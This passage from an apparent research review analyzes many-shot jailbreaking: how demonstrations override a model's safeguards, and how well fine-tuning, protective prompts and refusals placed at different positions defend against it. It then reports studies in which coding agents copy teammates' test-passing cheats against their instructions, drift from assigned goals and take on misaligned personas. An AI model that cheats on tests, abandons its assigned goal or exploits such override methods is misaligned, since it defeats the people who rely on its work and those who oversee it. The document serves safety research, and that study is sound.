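Fine-tuning also changed the slopes of the NLL curves. For insults and two of the three sets of harmful requests, the slope became zero or slightly positive, so further demonstrations no longer made the unwanted replies more likely. A lower prior alone can't flatten or reverse a falling curve, so the training must have reduced the effect of the demonstrations.

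In set 1, the curve still fell after fine-tuning, but about half as steeply as with sanitization alone. Ackerman and Panickssery extend the line to estimate that harmful replies would begin at around 256 demonstrations, which would need about four times the context window they used. For the requests in set 1, the training appears to have delayed the override but not prevented it.

They attribute their success partly to the variety of formats in the training data, and report that the model didn't generalize beyond its training set without it. The number of demonstrations may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 demonstrations for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested on no more than 48. Anil and colleagues tested beyond their training range, training on up to 10 demonstrations and testing on up to 30. Neither study shows whether a flat curve would stay flat for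 hundreds of demonstrations.

Sanitization may also protect larger models less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because their small model couldn't interpret unfamiliar formats. When Anil and colleagues tested insults on Claude 2.0, changing the format altered the intercept but not the exponent, and seemed to make the demonstrations more effective.

The fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. Given up to 64 examples, the model learned a new task as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, which is within the margin of error, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long harmless conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's. The evidence on in-context learning is also narrow, because it comes from a single task with strings of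 digits and the training data included exercises with number sequences.

In another experiment, the researchers also trained the model to predict the unwanted replies inside the pasted dialogues. This made the curves much flatter. That result would follow from the two-mode theory if the training raised the probability of such text from users under the wanted mode. The researchers abandoned the method because the model might also have been learning to misbehave.

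### Protective prompts and safe demonstrations

Many companies begin every prompt with instructions to behave well. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, each sentence of such a protective prompt is evidence for the well-behaved mode, so it works like a lower prior. Their theorem 2 covers a protective prompt of s sentences drawn at random from that mode. With probability at least 1 − δ, some text can still override the model if it has the length in theorem 1 (with δ in place of ε) plus:

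(β′/β) × s + (σ/β) × √(s/δ) + 1

β and β′ are lower and upper limits on the average evidence per sentence, and σ² limits how fast its variance grows. For Llama 2 13B chat, the paper estimates β′/β at 1.5 and σ/β at 0.35. With δ = 0.1, a protective prompt of 10 sentences adds about 20 sentences to the sufficient length, and one of 100 adds about 162. The added length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the protective prompt, so no fixed prompt can rule out an override. In the experiment, the model's default protective prompt delayed the change in behavior by only about one sentence.

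The theorem of Wei and colleagues appears to favor the defender. It also covers safe demonstrations, in which the model refuses a harmful request, and gives this sufficient number:

k ≥ (1/Δ) × (log 2 + log(1/(1 − λ)) + log(1/ε))

The formula for safe demonstrations is the same as the one for harmful demonstrations, except that 1 − λ, the weight of the safe mode, replaces λ. With λ at one in a million, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, two safe demonstrations are enough, compared with nine harmful ones. Wei and colleagues used one or two safe demonstrations in their experiments.

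But this result applies only to prompts whose demonstrations are all safe. A model with such a small λ is already within a millionth of the safe mode's risk, so it doesn't need even two safe demonstrations. In a mixed prompt, the safe demonstrations must cancel the harmful ones. If every demonstration carries 2 nats of evidence, 64 harmful ones put the harmful mode ahead by 114 nats, and reversing that takes 58 refusals.

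A few refusals can still help against attacks that don't use demonstrations, because there is less evidence to cancel. In one test on Llama 2, safe demonstrations cut the success rate of such an attack from 21% to zero.

### Refusals, warnings and their position

Anil and colleagues tested opposing text on Claude 2.0, which gave harmful replies 61% of the time after 205 demonstrations. Placing 20 refusals in front of the demonstrations reduced the rate to 54%. A warning that the request might be a trick reduced it to 2%.

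The 20 refusals lowered the log-odds of a harmful response by about 0.29 nats, or 0.014 nats each. A harmful demonstration had an effect of similar size at this length, with each one between the 128th and the 205th adding about 0.012 nats in the deception category. Refusals and harmful demonstrations may therefore have canceled roughly one for one, as the two-mode theory predicts for demonstrations of equal strength. The warning lowered the log-odds by 4.3 nats, about as much as 300 refusals would at the same rate.

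The warning and the refusals also differed in position, so this doesn't show that warnings are better than examples. The refusals appeared only at the start, before 205 harmful demonstrations, while the warning appeared both at the start and after the final request.

Chen and colleagues added one refusal of a harmful request to prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations, varying only the refusal's position, and measured how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful replies. The last column gives the changes in log-odds.

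| Position of the refusal | Harmful replies | Effect of the refusal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | – |
| Start | 58.0% | 0.2 |
| Middle | 42.5% | 0.9 |
| End | 4.2% | 3.7 |

The same refusal had about 16 times as much effect at the end as at the start. It also did more there than ten refusals added by the method of Wei and colleagues, which reduced the rate only to 55%. With the refusal at the end, the rate of harmful replies stayed at about 4% or less with up to 256 demonstrations, in tests of four models that included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. (The baseline is slightly uncertain, because the paper gives the 63.5% for 32 demonstrations in one place and for 64 in another.)

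"At the end" means after the request the model is supposed to answer. This complicates the result because the last thing the model reads is a refusal of a different request, and it might continue in the same way without properly considering its own task. Results on harmless tasks suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, so the model could evidently still find and answer the right question.

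Larger numbers of opposing examples can do more harm to a model's performance on ordinary tasks. When Zhang and colleagues added eight benign demonstrations to ordinary prompts, the average score of Qwen3-VL-30B on standard tests fell from 79.1 to 76.8, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 59.2 to 56.1. The researchers think the examples overload the context and can make a model refuse too much.

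They therefore propose adding the examples only when a separate detector is unsure whether a prompt is harmful. The system would answer clearly harmless prompts as usual and refuse clearly harmful ones. This avoids most of the downside, but the protection then depends on how well the detector recognizes harmful prompts.

### How many demonstrations an instruction is worth

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, propose measuring the worth of a task description by the number of extra demonstrations that a learner without the description would need to predict equally well.

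In their main example, the learner estimates d unknown numbers from noisy demonstrations. The description gives estimates of all these numbers with precision c, on a scale where each demonstration adds about 1. If the description is certainly about the right task and the learner knows almost nothing else, the description is worth c + d + 1 demonstrations. With five unknown numbers and a precision of 100, it is worth 106 demonstrations.

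The description is worth far fewer demonstrations if it might be about the wrong task. If there is a 10% chance that it is, the description is worth only 4.7 demonstrations at first, and making it more precise hardly helps because the learner can't tell whether it applies. After 100 demonstrations, the learner has good evidence about whether it applies, and the description is worth about 84 more demonstrations.

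The same reasoning applies to an instruction to be polite that comes before rude dialogues. Suppose the instruction applies with probability r, and the assistant never insults anybody when the instruction applies. The instruction then multiplies the prior of the insulting mode by 1 − r, which adds log(1/(1 − r)) nats to the deficit. This is 2.3 nats if r is 0.9 and 6.9 nats if r is 0.999.

The number of demonstrations an opposing instruction offsets depends on how much evidence each demonstration provides. An instruction that provides 2.3 nats offsets just over one rude dialogue at 2 nats, but about 190 at 0.012 nats each, the rate for Claude 2.0 in long prompts. A short warning can outweigh many demonstrations late in a long prompt, though the model's estimate of the warning's reliability limits this effect.

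Training can influence that trust. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on descriptions that were right 90% of the time. These models gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in tests where every description was right. By the same logic, a chat model whose training consistently rewarded following the developer's instructions should give them more weight.

Language models don't always use descriptions well. Nguyen and colleagues asked six of them to estimate an average from a few numbers and a description. For an ideal learner, the most precise description was worth 34.6 demonstrations. Each of the five models tested without reasoning got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal learner.

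When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the models that reasoned also relied less on descriptions that the demonstrations contradicted. This is correct for estimating an average, but it could be a weakness when the description is a safety instruction. A model that reads a hundred rude dialogues might conclude that the instruction to be polite doesn't apply. The experiments used only synthetic number tasks, so they don't show whether this happens.

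### What the effects of position mean for the theory

Chen and colleagues found that the effect of a refusal depends on where it stands. This contradicts the assumption of Wei and colleagues that earlier text has no effect on replies within a mode, which implies that a refusal's position shouldn't matter. Chen and colleagues' own theory doesn't explain the difference either, because it simply adds the shift that the refusal causes in the model's internal states to the shift from the harmful demonstrations.

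One possible repair is to give later demonstrations more weight. The three effects in the table fit a weight that halves about every eight demonstrations, since an effect of 3.7 nats at the end would fall to 0.9 after 16 more demonstrations and 0.2 after 32. But if weights faded this quickly, 32 demonstrations would already have 94% of the effect of an unlimited number. In the same study, Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful replies rose from 22% with 32 demonstrations to almost 40% with 256, so fading weights can't be the full explanation.

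A Bayesian learner can also be sensitive to order if its modes depend on earlier text, as Wolf and colleagues allow. The harmful mode would be expected to continue a run of 32 harmful replies, so under that mode a refusal would be less likely after the run than at the start of the prompt. The same refusal can therefore be stronger evidence against the harmful mode when it comes at the end.

The earlier finding that order hardly matters in long prompts comes from harmless tasks in which all the demonstrations supported the same behavior. When a prompt contains both harmful replies and refusals, the number of demonstrations needed for an override can depend on their order as well as their content. A teaching set has no order, so it doesn't fully describe what the model learns from in such a prompt.

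Developers can add protective text after everything the user has written, an advantage that theorem 2 doesn't account for. But in a conversation, each new turn pushes that text further back, so the system would have to add it again before every reply.

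## Unwanted behavior learned without an attacker

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the demonstrations. But a model can also pick up unwanted behavior without an attacker, from its own earlier replies, other agents' work or flawed examples.

### A model's own earlier replies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. In each turn, the model looked up a word's number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote its earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The model was less accurate at turn 100 when that share was larger.

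Prompt length doesn't explain why models do worse after earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were the exception, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Agents can drift away from an assigned goal in a similar way. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these replies the prompt contained, the further the agent drifted, which suggests that it was imitating them.

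In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the same kind of task, managing a stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to favor low-emission companies. Nearly all kept to the goal for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

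A model's correct replies can also become demonstrations of unwanted behavior if its instructions later change. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

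*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of demonstrations from other agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task that was impossible.

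The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. About 16,000 of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures count an agent once for each round it worked.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat, so part of this gap may arise because cheating is more likely on some problems than others. But after pooling ten comparisons with agents that worked alone or had an empty record, Vaid estimated that an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119, which raises the log-odds by 4.8 nats.

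The table converts several of the other results to log-odds. They concern GPT-5.6 Luna unless the table names another model.

| Change in what the agent saw | Agents that cheated | Change in log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 6% → 44% | +2.5 |
| A working cheat from an unnamed source | 7% → 20% | +1.3 |
| One accepted cheat | 44% → 96% | +3.4 |
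| One accepted cheat (GPT-4.1) | 9% → 86% | +4.1 |
| One accepted cheat (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 17% → 58% | +1.9 |
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% → 68% | −2.4 |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem | 32% → 70% | +1.6 |
| At least one cheating neighbor in a network | 2% → 44% | +3.7 |

Further accepted cheats had much less effect. Going from one to three raised the rate from 86% to 94% for GPT-4.1 and from 58% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Terra. In both models, the first cheat provided about nine times as much evidence as each of the next two.

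Rejecting a cheat didn't undo its effect on later agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The habit also carried over to new problems, though mainly within the same conversation. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without the earlier exposure. The carryover may have been stronger in the original conversation because it contained the agent's own cheat as well as its teammate's. In a separate test, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was labeled as their own earlier attempt.

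The network result is harder to interpret than the others. Each agent saw the work of six neighbors, so the 3.7 nats may reflect several cheats instead of one. Agents with cheating neighbors may also have been working on a problem where cheating was more tempting. The networks used two problems, and on one of them all 3,055 agents followed the rules, even though each network contained a planted cheater.

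### Different models copy different cheats

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they cheated on coding tests, then gave other models the cheating models' code as reference solutions to different tasks. The table shows how often five of these other models cheated after seeing code from the more influential of two cheating models.

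| Model | 3 solutions | 5 solutions | 10 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Code from agents that had received only part of the cheaters' training led to almost no cheating, so the starting rates were probably close to zero. If Claude Opus 4.7's starting rate was below 1%, the first three solutions provided an average of at least 1.6 nats of evidence each. The next two provided about 0.5 nats each, and the last five about 0.14 each.

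The two studies don't show that one company's models are safer. Vaid found that every OpenAI model tested cheated more after an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated often and GPT-5.5 hardly ever. The studies used different models and different cheats, and a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't make it work. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise code that had failed the tests, it cheated in 14% to 25% of those cases after seeing code from the same cheater.

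An informal check by a software engineer also found no copying in Claude models. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, ran Anthropic's coding agent 200 times on a small project with a test it could pass only by cheating. Some versions of the project already contained an approved cheat. The agent never copied it, but it also never removed it in the 80 runs where the code contained it.

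Each copied cheat can become a demonstration for the next agent. Suppose a small share x of the passing solutions are cheats, and each agent sees k of them. The agent has a chance of about k × x of seeing a cheat. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing exactly one, and u the probability that it solves the task honestly without seeing any. Cheats then make up about k × x × θ / u of the next round's passing solutions, so their share changes by a factor of:

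R = k × θ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 on tasks that agents solve 80% of the time and 1.67 on tasks that they solve 30% of the time. Cheating spreads more easily on hard tasks because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats. Hu and colleagues estimated that R was above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the code included comments justifying the cheat.

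### Why one example can be enough

Claude 2.0 needed roughly 120 demonstrations to comply with half of the deception requests, while a single accepted cheat was enough to make most GPT-4.1 agents cheat. Part of the difference is that the GPT-4.1 agents had a weaker prior against the behavior. An agent that cheats 7% of the time is only 2.6 nats from even odds. If the courteous assistant started with a one-in-a-million chance of insulting somebody, the same 4.8 nats would raise it only to about one in 8,400. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly raises the possibility that, in a real case of misbehavior spreading between agents, the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

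The example may also be unusually informative because it supplies a method as well as a precedent. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat showed code that passed. But the method alone doesn't seem to explain most of the effect, since a working cheat from an unnamed source added only 1.3 nats. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, compared with 11 of 84 when the experimenters had written it.

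Doubt about whether cheating is allowed probably contributes a lot. The instructions forbade cheating, but the system accepted it in the record. One sentence about how acceptance worked, with no demonstration, added 2.5 nats. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple classifier of internal states, to detect permission to cheat in Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35.

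Agents can infer a reason to cheat from seeing honest work fail. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The simple two-mode formula predicts the opposite, that honest examples make cheating less likely.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior caused by narrow bad examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, gave misaligned answers after examples of bad financial advice. Researchers first observed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, and in 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that demonstrations alone could cause it. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team explains it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context increased the misalignment.

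Liu and colleagues replicated the effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro with ten separate sets of eight demonstrations on each of two subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after demonstrations of risky financial advice, and 32.3% of the time after demonstrations of reckless advice about extreme sports. The rates were nearly as high on 35 questions unrelated to either subject, so the misalignment extended beyond advice about money and sports.

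In the same study, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.6% when the bad financial advice appeared as quoted documents instead of demonstrations. The same advice therefore added about 4.3 nats more when the prompt presented it as the assistant's behavior. Labeling the exchanges as negative examples reduced the rate to zero. The content also mattered, because an instruction to continue in the style of safe documents produced no misaligned answers.

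Even harmless examples can change a model's behavior broadly. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as answers in the first person. No fact was objectionable or meant to identify him on its own. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half of the time. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

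Bigelow and colleagues' equation fitted the rise in this identity well. But examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona with up to 90 demonstrations. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples change the persona only if they point to a character the model already knows well from pretraining.

This fits what *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls the inference account. On that account, the model infers from bad examples in a narrow domain what kind of author would write them, and it applies that inference to every subject.

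*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt Berczi and colleagues' view that fine-tuning and demonstrations change the same underlying belief. In fine-tuned models, misbehavior was strongest on prompts whose internal representations were close to those of the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehavior. Models that took on a bad persona from a prompt showed no such trend. The number of demonstrations needed to produce a behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would produce it.

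### Override or a local norm?

Suppose the courteous assistant reads 100 rude dialogues and then insults the user. The dialogues may have overridden its disposition to be polite. Or it may still be trying to behave acceptably but have learned a local norm by concluding that this user enjoys insults.

The evidence from Vaid's labels and permission probe favors norm learning, at least in part, and so do Liu and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues describe the demonstrations as making a behavior "locally normative", and found that a system message marking the examples as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero.

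Norm learning doesn't easily explain all the results, though. The instructions forbade cheating, and a third of the agents still cheated after the reviewer had rejected the cheat. When an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty and cited the rule, 82% of agents still cheated if the record labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label. They may have trusted the record over the teammate, or the warning may have been too weak to restore their disposition not to cheat.

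The log-odds formula can't distinguish between the two explanations, because "cheating is allowed here" can be a mode like any other. An experiment could distinguish between them by varying the number of accepted cheats from one to several hundred. Half of the prompts would end with a credible statement from the developer that the acceptances were mistakes and the rule still applies. The other half would end with a neutral statement of the same length, since text at the end of a prompt can have a large effect regardless of its content.

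If the agents had only learned a norm, the correction should return cheating to its original rate, no matter how many cheats they had seen. If the cheats had overridden their disposition against cheating, the correction should reduce cheating by only a limited number of nats, and more cheats could reverse that reduction. Recording a permission probe at the same time would show whether cheating kept rising after the model stopped representing it as allowed.

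Vaid's most relevant experiment used one or two unlabeled cheats and up to two warnings. With one cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two. The warnings clearly reduced cheating, but two cheats are too few to show whether a longer record of cheating would have overcome the warnings.
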